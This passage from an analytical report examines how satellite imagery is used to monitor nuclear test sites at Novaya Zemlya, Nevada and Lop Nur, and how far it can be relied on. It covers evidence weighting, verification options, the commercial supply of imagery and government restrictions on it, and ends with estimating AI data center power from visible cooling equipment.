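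If the soil came from a tunnel, it would be one of the four signs that Shin and colleagues had not found. ROLES did not report the other three. Russia has announced no nuclear test in the two years since.

### Where analysts disagree

The 2023 images led to very different headlines. In *Satellite images show increased activity at nuclear test sites*, Cheung, Lendon and Watson quoted Cedric Leighton, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, who thought Russia was "gearing up for a possible nuclear test" but added that it might be making preparations only to scare the West. About two weeks later, The Barents Observer published *No signs of any imminent nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya*, based on images studied with Bellona. Bellona's head, Frederic Hauge, saw nothing at the tunnels beyond the continuing subcritical program.

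These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both reported that Russia was building at Severny and that there was no evidence of an imminent test, but CNN emphasized the growth of the site, while The Barents Observer emphasized the lack of test preparations.

The sources differ about the tunnels. Lewis told CNN that Russia had dug new ones in the past five or six years. The Barents Observer saw no sign of new tunnel construction in the preceding months, a much shorter period. Shin and colleagues reported that Russia had replaced at least three old tunnel entrances before July 2023. A rebuilt entrance could easily look like a new tunnel, and Lewis doesn't mention new Russian tunnels in his written summary. Unless other images show fresh excavation, it is safer to describe these as new entrances than as new tunnels.

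Analysts have also suggested different purposes for the large building at Severny. The Barents Observer, which reports that the building is 200 meters long, suggested it could replace Soviet-era facilities as part of Russia's modernization of its Arctic bases. Shin and colleagues listed it as possible storage. Lewis's suggestion of more staff is also plausible, and Russia could want the building for any of these purposes without having decided to test.

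Lewis also said that the site was now open all year, citing roads cleared of snow. Radar images from the following winter suggest that the two busiest tunnel sites were not. Shin and colleagues found no sign of activity at the suspected subcritical site between December and the end of January, and no major activity at the other between November and January. Vehicles returned to both by early February. Staff may stay in Severny through the winter while the tunnel crews stop work for the darkest months, although radar could miss people working inside the tunnels.

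The Barents Observer considered the D-11 tunnel the most likely site for any full nuclear test, and an image from October 2021 showed trucks and continuing work there. Shin and colleagues describe two tunnels outside the old testing area that could be D-11. They saw no activity at the first, Maintained Site No. 4. At the second, Russia may have destroyed the only entrance in 2021. Maintained Site No. 4 is the better match, because the second tunnel's coordinates put it about 19 kilometers from the site next to Severny, which is rather far for D-11. Whichever tunnel is D-11, it showed no sign of test preparations in 2023 and early 2024.

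### Subcritical work and readiness to test

Subcritical experiments would explain much of the activity around the tunnels. Russia conducted them near Severny from 1995 to 2000 and, according to its Defense Ministry and Russian media, has continued since. As at Lop Nur, slightly supercritical experiments could use the same facilities.

Russia also openly keeps the site ready for full nuclear tests. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin told the Defense Ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, to prepare for testing, but said Russia would test only if the United States did. That August, the defense minister and the head of Rosatom visited Novaya Zemlya. At the end of the month, a Russian diplomat played down the idea that Moscow was preparing a test (Giveh 2023, *Concerns Mount Over Possible New Nuclear Tests*). In November, Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT, saying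 it wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty.

Construction began before these decisions. Crews repaired the D-11 tunnel in 2016 and were building at Severny by 2021. That year the Defense Ministry, having completed two apartment buildings and a preschool, announced plans for 30 more facilities for the test site by 2030. Putin's order may have sped up the work or changed its purpose, but much of the work was part of a longer modernization program.

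Russia's statements became more pointed after President Trump's October 2025 announcement about nuclear testing. On 5 November Putin asked ministries and intelligence agencies for proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov recommended starting preparations at once and said Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice. This claim is believable because the site appears to have six usable tunnels.

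### The Burevestnik missile

Much of the traffic on Novaya Zemlya is unrelated to the tunnels. Russia also uses the archipelago to test the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor and designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The launch site, at Pankovo, is about 55 kilometers southwest of the tunnels, based on published coordinates. Russia moved the flights there after an accident near the White Sea in August 2019 killed at least five nuclear specialists.

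Analysts can see more of the preparations for a missile flight because much of the work happens outdoors. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) identified apparent launch preparations on 16 August 2021 in radar images from Capella Space. Analysts can also check other evidence, such as ships' positions and airspace closure notices.

Tests are still difficult to date from imagery. In August 2025 Decker Eveleth of the Center for Naval Analyses saw workers packing up equipment and inferred that Russia had carried out a flight test, according to RFE/RL's *An Arctic Test Of A 'Flying Nuclear Reactor'*. Russia didn't announce a successful flight until late October, when it said the missile had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed that a test had taken place. Eveleth may have identified an earlier, unannounced flight, or the workers may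 have packed up for another reason.

The missile is a good alternative explanation for ships, aircraft and visits by Rosatom, which is believed to have led its development. The EurAsian Times' *‘Mysterious Tunnel’ At Russia’s Nuclear Testing Ground Spotted* linked the missile to activity that ROLES reported in September 2024, including a transport ship in the Matochkin Strait and two Rosatom planes at the airport. The missile is a poor explanation for spoil outside a test tunnel, because the launch site is far away and crews there have no obvious need for the tunnels.

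The missile is also believed to leave a radioactive trail, so radioactive particles in the air near Novaya Zemlya would not by themselves indicate an underground explosion. Specialists would have to identify the radioactive substances and trace where the wind had carried them from.

The latest satellite findings, from August 2026, again concern the Burevestnik missile. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, reports that the aircraft-tracking group AviVector found a radar plane and one of Russia's two Il-976 planes, which track missiles and record test data, at Rogachevo on 19 August. The second Il-976 arrived a few days later. Ships had also taken up positions on both sides of the archipelago. In The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), a Norwegian analyst said the planes might indicate preparations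 for another flight.

Rogachevo also serves the nuclear test site. Helicopters based there take staff to both Pankovo and Severny, so a busy airfield alone doesn't show which program is active. No analyst appears to have published 2026 images of the tunnels, so the public can't tell whether the spoil ROLES saw has kept growing, or whether Russia has begun the preparations Belousov recommended.

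## Could imagery tell a permitted experiment from a banned one?

Imagery probably can't tell the two apart if the banned experiment is very small. Subcritical experiments and tests just above the zero-yield line can use the same tunnels, trucks and instruments. The best evidence for this comes from Nevada, where the United States declares its subcritical experiments and analysts can see what that work looks like from above.

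### What declared work looks like in Nevada

The American experiments take place in PULSE, the underground laboratory formerly called U1a. Scientists put the plutonium and explosives in a sealed vessel inside a mined chamber known as a zero room. The vessel contains the radioactive debris, so they can reuse the room, according to NNSS. Little of the laboratory reaches the surface except the tops of two elevator shafts and a cable shaft.

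The laboratory has been expanding for years. ExchangeMonitor's *U1a mining expansion to wrap in 2026, NNSA says* (2022) described two mining projects that ran nearly around the clock. The contractor finished the smaller one in mid-2022. ExchangeMonitor later gave completion dates of late 2027 for the larger one and late fiscal 2030 for a new X-ray machine to record plutonium experiments. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Posture of the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation* (2024) also lists a machine called ZEUS. The United States is installing it deep underground to measure how close an experiment comes to a self-sustaining chain reaction, the criterion that separates permitted experiments from banned ones.

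Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk in 2023 that Russian and Chinese analysts would see the same kind of heavy construction at the American site, above U1a, that worries Americans at Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur.

Shin and colleagues saw less activity in Nevada in 2023 and early 2024. There was regular vehicle traffic, but they saw no heavy machinery moving at the critical facilities, even though the larger mining project was unfinished. They explained that a satellite would photograph machinery at PULSE only if it passed over while a crew was taking the equipment to the elevator. The same lawful program can therefore look very busy in one set of images and almost idle in another.

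They concluded that with satellite images alone, it is "nearly impossible" to distinguish conventional explosions, subcritical experiments and very small supercritical ones in tunnels or underground laboratories. To be confident, they would have needed a much stronger sign, such as a device going into the tunnel.

The declared explosion in P-Tunnel on 30 September 2026 makes a better trial possible than in 2023, when the published images showed only the aftermath. Someone could buy images from the weeks before the explosion, mix them with images from ordinary weeks, and ask analysts who don't know the dates to pick out the preparations.

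If declared work in Nevada involves round-the-clock digging, new equipment and steady traffic, the same activity elsewhere shows neither a violation nor compliance. Lewis and Pellegrino's annotated tour of the Russian site, *Welcome to Novaya Zemlya!*, attributes the growth of a spoil pile between 2004 and 2013 to subcritical experiments. That is a reasonable guess, but digging for slightly supercritical experiments could produce the same pile.

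The Nevada comparison is limited because Russian and Chinese analysts can't check the American description of the experiments from orbit and have to take it on trust. Nevada is also a poor control for the deep drilling at Lop Nur, because the recent American work has mostly extended an existing laboratory.

Very small experiments might take place away from test sites. Shin and colleagues cite a declassified US intelligence report from 1995 indicating that China had conducted some hydronuclear tests elsewhere in the early 1990s before moving them to Lop Nur. Analysts watching only Lop Nur would have missed the earlier tests.

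### How much should an ambiguous sign change our minds?

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a state is secretly testing at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. New tunnels then appear. The analyst thinks satellites would show new tunnels with a probability of 0.9 if the state were testing and 0.7 if it were only keeping the site ready:

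new odds = 0.25 × (0.9 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.32

new probability = 0.32 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 24 percent

The table adds three other kinds of evidence. All the probabilities are illustrative, not measured. The claim in the second row is that a test took place between the dates of two images.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnels | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
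| No change between two images | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 17% |
| Drilling into a suspected blast cavity | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% |
| Fresh radioactive xenon traced to the site | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 96% |

New tunnels are weak evidence because they are common whether the experiment is permitted or banned. Drilling into a cavity is much stronger evidence of a banned test, because scientists may drill to collect debris samples after a nuclear test but have little reason to do so after an experiment in a sealed vessel. Satellites would usually miss this drilling, though, or the state might not do it, so failing to see it would lower the 20 percent probability of a banned test only to about 15 percent.

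Xenon has the highest ratio in the table because fission produces it and chemical explosions don't, but satellites can't detect it. The strongest signs they can detect would be equipment that only a nuclear test needs, or ground movement too large for any plausible chemical explosion. A test with a yield of a few tons might show neither.

Analysts can also go wrong by combining weak signs as if they were independent. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would together raise a probability of 20 percent to almost 50 percent. But a new tunnel normally comes with a road, a power line, a spoil pile and trucks, so once an analyst has counted the tunnel, the other four add almost no evidence.

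### What imagery can still do

Satellite images are more useful for checking what governments say. If a state claims that a tunnel is closed but images show trucks still going in, outsiders can challenge the claim without revealing secrets. Shin and colleagues consider this one of the main uses of commercial images, along with following long-term trends.

Images can also help other investigators decide where to look. The CTBT's protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers, about 1 percent of Lop Nur, and its width to 50 kilometers in any direction. The CTBTO's approximate locations for the two seismic events of June 2020 are almost 60 kilometers apart, so one inspection area couldn't include both. Images of a fresh spoil pile or a newly used road could help inspectors choose an area.

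Satellite images make large preparations hard to hide. By the scaling used for Lop Nur, a cavity that could muffle a 10-kiloton explosion in hard rock would have a volume of about 335,000 cubic meters. Digging it would produce about 500,000 cubic meters of loose rock, more than 30 times the estimated volume of the spoil pile outside Punggye-ri's North Portal. A state could spread the rock around, but moving it would take months, and satellites could photograph the work.

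The treaty asks its members to consider adding satellite monitoring to the verification system, but they haven't added it. Any member may still use its own satellites to support a request for an inspection. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out that governments may be unable to share classified evidence and that others may not trust it if they do. Commercial images avoid much of this problem because anyone can buy the same picture.

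### Visits to the test sites

Governments have already allowed a few visits to their test sites. In 2003 Russia flew the CTBTO's head over Novaya Zemlya by helicopter, measured radiation and explained its subcritical experiments. In 2023 the United States showed the Nevada site to the CTBTO's current head, Robert Floyd, and later to 13 experts from outside government.

Several groups want to make such visits regular. The Arms Control Association says that in 2005 it and other groups proposed confidence-building measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In 2026, Rodgers and Bermudez proposed that the United States, Russia and China exchange visits to Nevada, Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur.

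Chalmers and Wingo, of the London verification group VERTIC, suggest a modest first step in which the host declares which tunnels and buildings it uses and for what, then lets visitors look around, ask questions and read selected records. Drilling logs, for instance, could support a claim that a borehole was for prospecting. A host could still mislead its visitors, but it would have to keep its story consistent with everything they saw.

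Declarations would also make satellite images more informative. If a state had declared all the tunnels it uses for permitted work, activity at any other tunnel would be hard to explain innocently. Suppose this reduced the probability of seeing such activity without secret testing from 70 percent to 10 percent. An analyst who initially put the probability of secret testing at 20 percent would then raise it to 69 percent after seeing the activity, instead of 24 percent.

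Visits can also backfire. In the 1990s, Russia invited American and British officials to facilities connected with the Soviet biological weapons program. The hosts denied access arbitrarily and gave contradictory explanations, which deepened the visitors' distrust. Russian officials visited American sites in return, and a Russian broadcast claimed that the drug company Pfizer was making biological weapons.

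Chalmers and Wingo conclude that visits work best before anyone makes a public accusation. Once accused, the host has to prove that something didn't happen, and the accuser has to back down in public if the visit clears the host. By this reasoning, the US accusation of February 2026 made a useful visit to Lop Nur harder to arrange.

In October 2026 the Trump administration was nevertheless pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). "Nuclear sites" could mean missile bases or production plants as well as test sites. Even a visit to Lop Nur would reveal little about an explosion six years earlier unless China let the visitors take measurements or samples.

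### Measuring radiation during an experiment

A visitor who sees a tunnel between experiments can't tell how much energy the last one released, but a radiation detector beside the experiment could show this. Jones and von Hippel (1997), in *Transparency measures for subcritical experiments under the CTBT*, calculated that measuring the total radiation, even through substantial shielding, should be enough to rule out nuclear yields above a few grams of TNT.

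A rough calculation shows why such a small yield is detectable. One gram of TNT equals 4,184 joules, and a single fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules:

fissions per gram of TNT equivalent = 4,184 ÷ (3.2 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 130 trillion

If two neutrons from each fission escaped, about 23 billion would reach a detector 3 meters away with a face of 100 square centimeters. If shielding let through only one in a million, about 23,000 would still reach it.

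The detector would measure yield, while the American standard concerns whether the chain reaction sustains itself. An experiment could become supercritical for an instant and still release less energy than a gram of TNT. The detector might miss this technical violation, but it would easily detect an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms or more.

Frank von Hippel returned to the subject in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites* (2020), after the US accusation against Russia. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, took up the idea in June 2023, proposing that countries observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. She said the United States was willing to host international observers to develop the method.

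Weapons laboratories have reason to be cautious about precise measurements, which could reveal details of a warhead's design. Chalmers and Wingo report that the United States has evaluated equipment for monitoring test sites, partly on how intrusive it is, but hasn't published the results. One compromise would be a detector that shows only whether the radiation exceeded an agreed level. Both sides would have to trust the device. The host might want to inspect it for hidden sensors, and the visitors might want to check it for tampering.

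The method also covers only the experiments that observers attend. A state could invite them to one tunnel and test in another, so monitoring the rest of the site would still require seismic stations and satellites.

States had not agreed to Hruby's proposal by October 2026, when the Arms Control Association was still urging the nuclear powers to begin technical talks on voluntary measures.

### On-site inspection under the treaty

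In an inspection, unlike a visit, the inspectors are looking for a violation and the host doesn't choose what they investigate. If the CTBT were in force, any member state could request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. The inspectors could measure radioactivity, listen for aftershocks and search for underground cavities.

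The host country could restrict access to areas of up to 4 square kilometers each, with a combined limit of 50 square kilometers. That limit is only 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area, but a single 4-square-kilometer area has ample space for a tunnel entrance and its support buildings. Inspectors would still have the right to observe open ground within a restricted area from its boundary.

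Chalmers and Wingo, drawing on a National Academies study, say that an inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. An inspection could therefore miss an explosion of 5 or 10 tons, the size that the June 2020 signal suggests if China didn't use decoupling.

Inspectors would also need to arrive soon after an explosion, because two of the most useful gases for them decay quickly. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of any argon-37 decays in 35. By December 2026, any argon-37 from an explosion in June 2020 would have halved more than 60 times, leaving practically nothing to detect. Inspectors could still look for a cavity or drill for longer-lived debris, but they would first need a good idea of where to drill.

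In November 2026 the CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Some played the inspectors, and others represented the inspected state and the countries that had requested the inspection. Floyd told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that Russian experts were taking part. The CTBTO cannot carry out real inspections until the treaty enters into force.

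### Agreeing on what counts as a test

Rodgers and Bermudez also want the five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate a common definition of a nuclear test. The Arms Control Association says these countries already share one. A joint written statement wouldn't help analysts see inside a tunnel, but it would show whether the association is right and make it harder for a government to claim later that it had understood the ban differently.

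A broader ban might have been easier to monitor from space. During the CTBT negotiations, Brazil, Germany, Sweden and others wanted to ban test preparations as well as explosions. France, Russia and the United States objected that this would be too difficult and expensive to verify. Egypt, India, Iran and several other countries wanted the treaty to cover subcritical experiments. Under either version, fresh digging and instrument trailers at Lop Nur or in Nevada would have been much stronger evidence of a violation, though states would have argued over which work was maintenance.

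If the United States is determined to test, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest loosening the ban instead to allow very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. They concede that this might slightly weaken the norm against testing but prefer it to unrestrained secret tests.

A 500-ton limit has the advantage of matching the yield the CTBTO's network can reliably identify. But with a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons could look like one of 500 tons, so monitors would need access to the tunnels as well as seismic data. The limit would also permit explosions that help a state develop small fission weapons. If China did set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020, it could probably have done so legally under this rule by letting others watch.

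## Who controls the images, and how are errors caught?

A few companies take nearly all the sharp images that analysts use, and governments are among their most important customers. The two main American companies, Planet and Vantor, restricted images of the Middle East during the 2026 war with Iran, but no one has reported a restriction at Punggye-ri, Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya. Analysts have no formal system for catching misread images, so they rely on rival teams, later evidence and their own willingness to publish corrections.

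### Suppliers and prices

Planet, which has more than 200 satellites, is often the only company with an image of a place on a given date, as Hanham, Lewis and colleagues noted in *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (2018). Vantor, formerly Maxar, takes sharper pictures, including the two that CSIS used to study Lop Nur in 2020. The third big supplier, the European aerospace company Airbus, sells optical and radar images.

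According to *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), defense and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50 percent in a year. Planet has also sold the German government exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity (Planet, 2026).

Images from Europe's Sentinel satellites and the American Landsat program are free. Even the sharpest Sentinel optical images, with 10-meter pixels, are too coarse for most of this work, though they can help date the start of construction. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take over.

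Resellers of commercial images usually set a minimum order, typically around 25 square kilometers for an existing image and 100 for a new one. At the lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists gives, $15 per square kilometer, the cheapest existing image would cost about $375, which fits CJR's report that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. A new image costs more because the customer is paying the operator to point a satellite at the site. At an assumed $30 per square kilometer:

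one new image = 100 km² × $30 = $3,000

one new image a week for a year = 52 × $3,000 = $156,000

Few research groups can afford to buy images of even one small part of a test site for long, so they depend partly on suppliers' generosity. Airbus, for example, gave the James Martin Center radar images of Punggye-ri and considered its requests for new ones case by case.

### How governments can limit access

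Since 1992, every American operator of commercial imaging satellites has needed a license from NOAA. The license allows the government to order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a publisher, it is hard to challenge as a violation of press freedom. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power. Under rules updated in 2020, any restriction must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

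The government can also buy up the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of IKONOS, then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, argues that this worked because the market was tiny. A government trying it today would have to pay many companies in several countries. Foreign competition has also weakened legal limits. The United States long limited commercial images of Israel to a resolution of 2 meters, but NOAA relaxed the limit to 0.4 meters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images.

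Ukraine lost access in a different way in March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Kyiv. DW (2025) reported that Maxar had confirmed disabling Ukraine's access to its images through a US government program. The program is the main portal for commercial images that the US government has already bought, according to an official statement quoted by RBC-Ukraine. Users of the service said access had returned by 12 March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. Such a suspension wouldn't affect researchers who buy their own images, but it shows how quickly Washington can cut off a user who relies on its purchases.

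### The 2026 war with Iran

The restrictions during the Iran war affected paying customers. On 6 March, a week after the war began, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Both Planet and Vantor said at the time that no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

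On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet would now release them only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. However, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Vantor told Reuters the government had not contacted it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the government saw no need to ask Vantor because it already had its own controls.

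The stated aim was to keep Iran from using the images to target American and allied forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran, which has its own satellite images, had used any from American companies. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center accepted the concern about targeting but thought a two-week delay would solve it. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment, since published images had contradicted official accounts of the war. That is possible, but radar stations and hangars stay in place for more than two weeks, so older images could still help an enemy choose targets.

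SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access to its Middle East images. Access was still only partly restored in November, when Ollie Ballinger, an open-source analyst, and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote about the restrictions for *The New York Times*. Their article, summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), stresses that the US government is the satellite companies' largest customer. This makes a polite government request hard to refuse. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could give officials more leverage.

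None of the three main test sites lies in the region Planet restricted. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, an October 2026 notice from the image reseller Apollo Mapping, says similar zones covered "some places in Europe and North America" but does not name the places. Novaya Zemlya is in Europe and Nevada is in North America, but nothing connects the zones to either site.

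Washington has little reason to restrict images of Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya, because images of construction there support its complaints about China and Russia. If the United States prepared an explosive test in Nevada, however, it could ask American companies to withhold images, and analysts would have to turn to foreign suppliers. A 14-day delay in releasing images would barely affect research on construction, which takes months, but it could easily hide the last preparations for a test until after the explosion.

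Some researchers want a supplier that depends less on governments. Common Space, a nonprofit co-founded by a former Maxar project manager, plans a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. It still has to raise the money and find somewhere to operate outside US control.

### The analysts and their funders

Many outside analysts learned the work in government. Renny Babiarz, who found the drill rigs at Lop Nur, previously worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government. Such training helps an analyst recognize unusual equipment, but people with the same training may make the same assumptions. The field is also small, so even rival teams may include former colleagues. Joseph Rodgers, who co-wrote the CSIS study of the alleged 2020 test, had earlier co-written *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* with Jeffrey Lewis.

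Much of the money for this research comes from organizations and governments that want to limit nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, paid for Lewis and Pellegrino's tour of Novaya Zemlya, and Britain's Foreign Office supported the four-site study by Shin and colleagues. Lewis told Gudbergsdottir that public images could weaken a common American argument against the CTBT, which is that Russia can't be trusted.

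Readers should know about these interests, but they don't seem to have determined the results. Lewis's group published some of the most widely reported images of construction at the Russian and Chinese sites, which opponents of the treaty could use to support their case. Companies that sell analysis have different incentives, since a dramatic finding can bring in customers.

The James Martin Center is also losing the graduate school that houses it. In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all in-person programs at the Middlebury Institute, and in April 2026 its leaders decided to close the remaining online master's programs. Soka University of America is buying the Monterey campus and will continue some graduate programs there from fall 2027, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*.

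The center will continue as part of Middlebury, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. Its director formally opened the Vermont office in September 2026 (Potter 2026, *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter*). The greater risk may be to recruitment, because Pellegrino and Grace Liu both graduated from the institute. Liu's work helped the center find a suspected North Korean uranium-enrichment plant in 2018.

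### Choosing where and when to look

The search for that plant began with leaks. In the podcast episode *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site*, Lewis, Stein and LaFoy (2018) discuss how a South Korean newspaper reported that US officials had located a secret plant, and how another research group then published a version of its name. Researchers at the James Martin Center worked out the correct spelling, Kangson, and found a place of that name near Pyongyang that was full of large industrial buildings. They watched every video they could find of the local steelworks and tile factory, matched the scenes to buildings, and crossed those buildings off their list.

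This was careful work, but it started from a leaked claim that an enrichment plant existed at a place called Kangson. Analysts who begin with a leak can't treat the leak and their own finding as fully independent evidence.

Analysts' searches also depend on funding. Melissa Hanham, who led the center's crowd-sourcing project, told NV5 Geospatial Software that the team received funding for images before choosing the sites. The project's published list of sites includes Punggye-ri and Novaya Zemlya but not Lop Nur.

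Sharp images usually exist only for places that someone asked a satellite to photograph. Rodgers and Bermudez had so few images of Lop Nur from spring 2020 partly for this reason, and no one can order a picture of the past. Once a site attracts attention, customers order more images and see more activity. Suppose trucks stand outside a tunnel on 10 percent of days. The chance of seeing them at least once is:

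with 2 images a year: 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent

with 50 images a year: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99 percent

An analyst could mistake this difference for new activity at the tunnel even though the traffic had not changed. Reporting the number of images examined, including those that showed nothing, makes the mistake much easier to avoid.

Suppliers also choose which images to release. Early in the Iran war, Vantor gave the press some images for free, and most showed damage to Iranian sites. Even if every image was accurate, the selection could give a one-sided picture of the war.

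### Catching mistakes

Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum* warns that analysts can do harm by publishing sloppy work, sometimes out of inexperience. The most basic safeguard is to publish the date and coordinates of each image. The Federation of American Scientists does this in its report on data centers, so a skeptical reader can find the same building in images from other dates.

When a supplier has an interest in what its images show, images from other sources can help analysts check them. *Washington Post* reporters did this before using pictures released by Iran to count damaged structures at US bases. They laid the pictures over older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and the comparison suggested that the Iranian pictures were genuine. Analysts could check Chinese or Russian images of a test site in the same way.

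A second team's work can expose errors of interpretation, such as when ROLES described horizontal tunnels at Lop Nur as vertical. In 1997, data from a second seismic station showed that an alarm over a Russian test was false.

At Punggye-ri, 38 North identified a possible pit for digging up sealing material, and needed journalists' photographs from the ground to recognize that it was a landslide. The mistake mattered because digging up such material would have been a sign of test preparations.

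Beyond Parallel first identified a shed near Tunnel 3 as a probable engineers' office. An office would imply that staff worked there regularly, whereas a shed could stand unused for months. In both cases, the group that made the mistake published the correction itself, to its credit, but readers of the original reports may never have seen it.

Geo4Nonpro, which the James Martin Center ran from 2016 to 2020, tried to get many more people to examine the images. The center invited 526 experts, including regional specialists and engineers, and 237 joined. They could compare images from different dates and pin comments to anything they recognized. Arms Control Wonk (2016) said that a separate team at the center would analyze the same sites, to see whether the crowd did better than in-house experts. Such a comparison could give the field a measured error rate, which it mostly lacks.

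The crowd's readings weren't fully independent, though. In the 2018 version of the site, users opening a map saw everyone else's pins unless they switched them off. A newcomer who sees five pins labeled "tunnel" is more likely to interpret the feature as a tunnel. In a 2020 notice, *Geo4Nonpro Project*, CNS said it hoped to host the site again eventually.

### How "probable" became a fact

Outside analysts have no common scale for words such as "possible" and "probable." US intelligence agencies do have one, on which "probable" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. Even a carefully chosen "probable" therefore leaves a substantial chance that the claim is wrong, and people who repeat the claim can easily drop the word.

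The uncertainty about Kangson disappeared from public descriptions almost immediately. The written introduction to the July 2018 podcast said the team had the "(probable) location" of North Korea's original enrichment site, but the headline in *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, was "Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site." Lewis himself said "we found it" in the podcast, and the summary of the center's October report called Kangson a "uranium-enrichment facility," although a heading in the same report called it "suspected."

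Other experts disagreed with the identification. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, argued in a December 2020 article for 38 North that the building was more likely to make parts for enrichment machines than to enrich uranium. In September 2024, North Korea released photographs of Kim Jong Un in an enrichment hall. It did not say where the hall was, but the IAEA found the pictures consistent with the main building at Kangson. The headline was probably right, but the evidence to justify such confidence came six years later, from photographs taken inside a plant.

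## Does the same method work better on AI data centers?

Satellite images are a better guide to the size of an AI data center than to the size of a nuclear test. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the machinery that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where analysts can count it. They can often check their estimates against permits and company statements. But as with nuclear test sites, the images don't show what happens inside, so analysts can't see whether the chips are training a new AI model, answering users' questions or standing idle.

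An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers with specialized AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion.

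Power companies and local residents want to know how much electricity and water AI data centers will use. The Federation of American Scientists cites a forecast that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent. Investors and governments want to know how much computing capacity a company or a rival country has. Announcements often give only a site's final size, and estimates go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a year-old figure for the largest site is too low by a factor of about three.

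### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its team finds data centers and estimates their computing capacity. The work usually starts with a tip, much as the search for Kangson did. After *The New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

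Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or warehouse. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often under a roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only truck bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

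The team then dates the construction using free Sentinel-2 images, which are sharp enough to show when crews clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on each cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

The fans are the key to the power estimate. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is:

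IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

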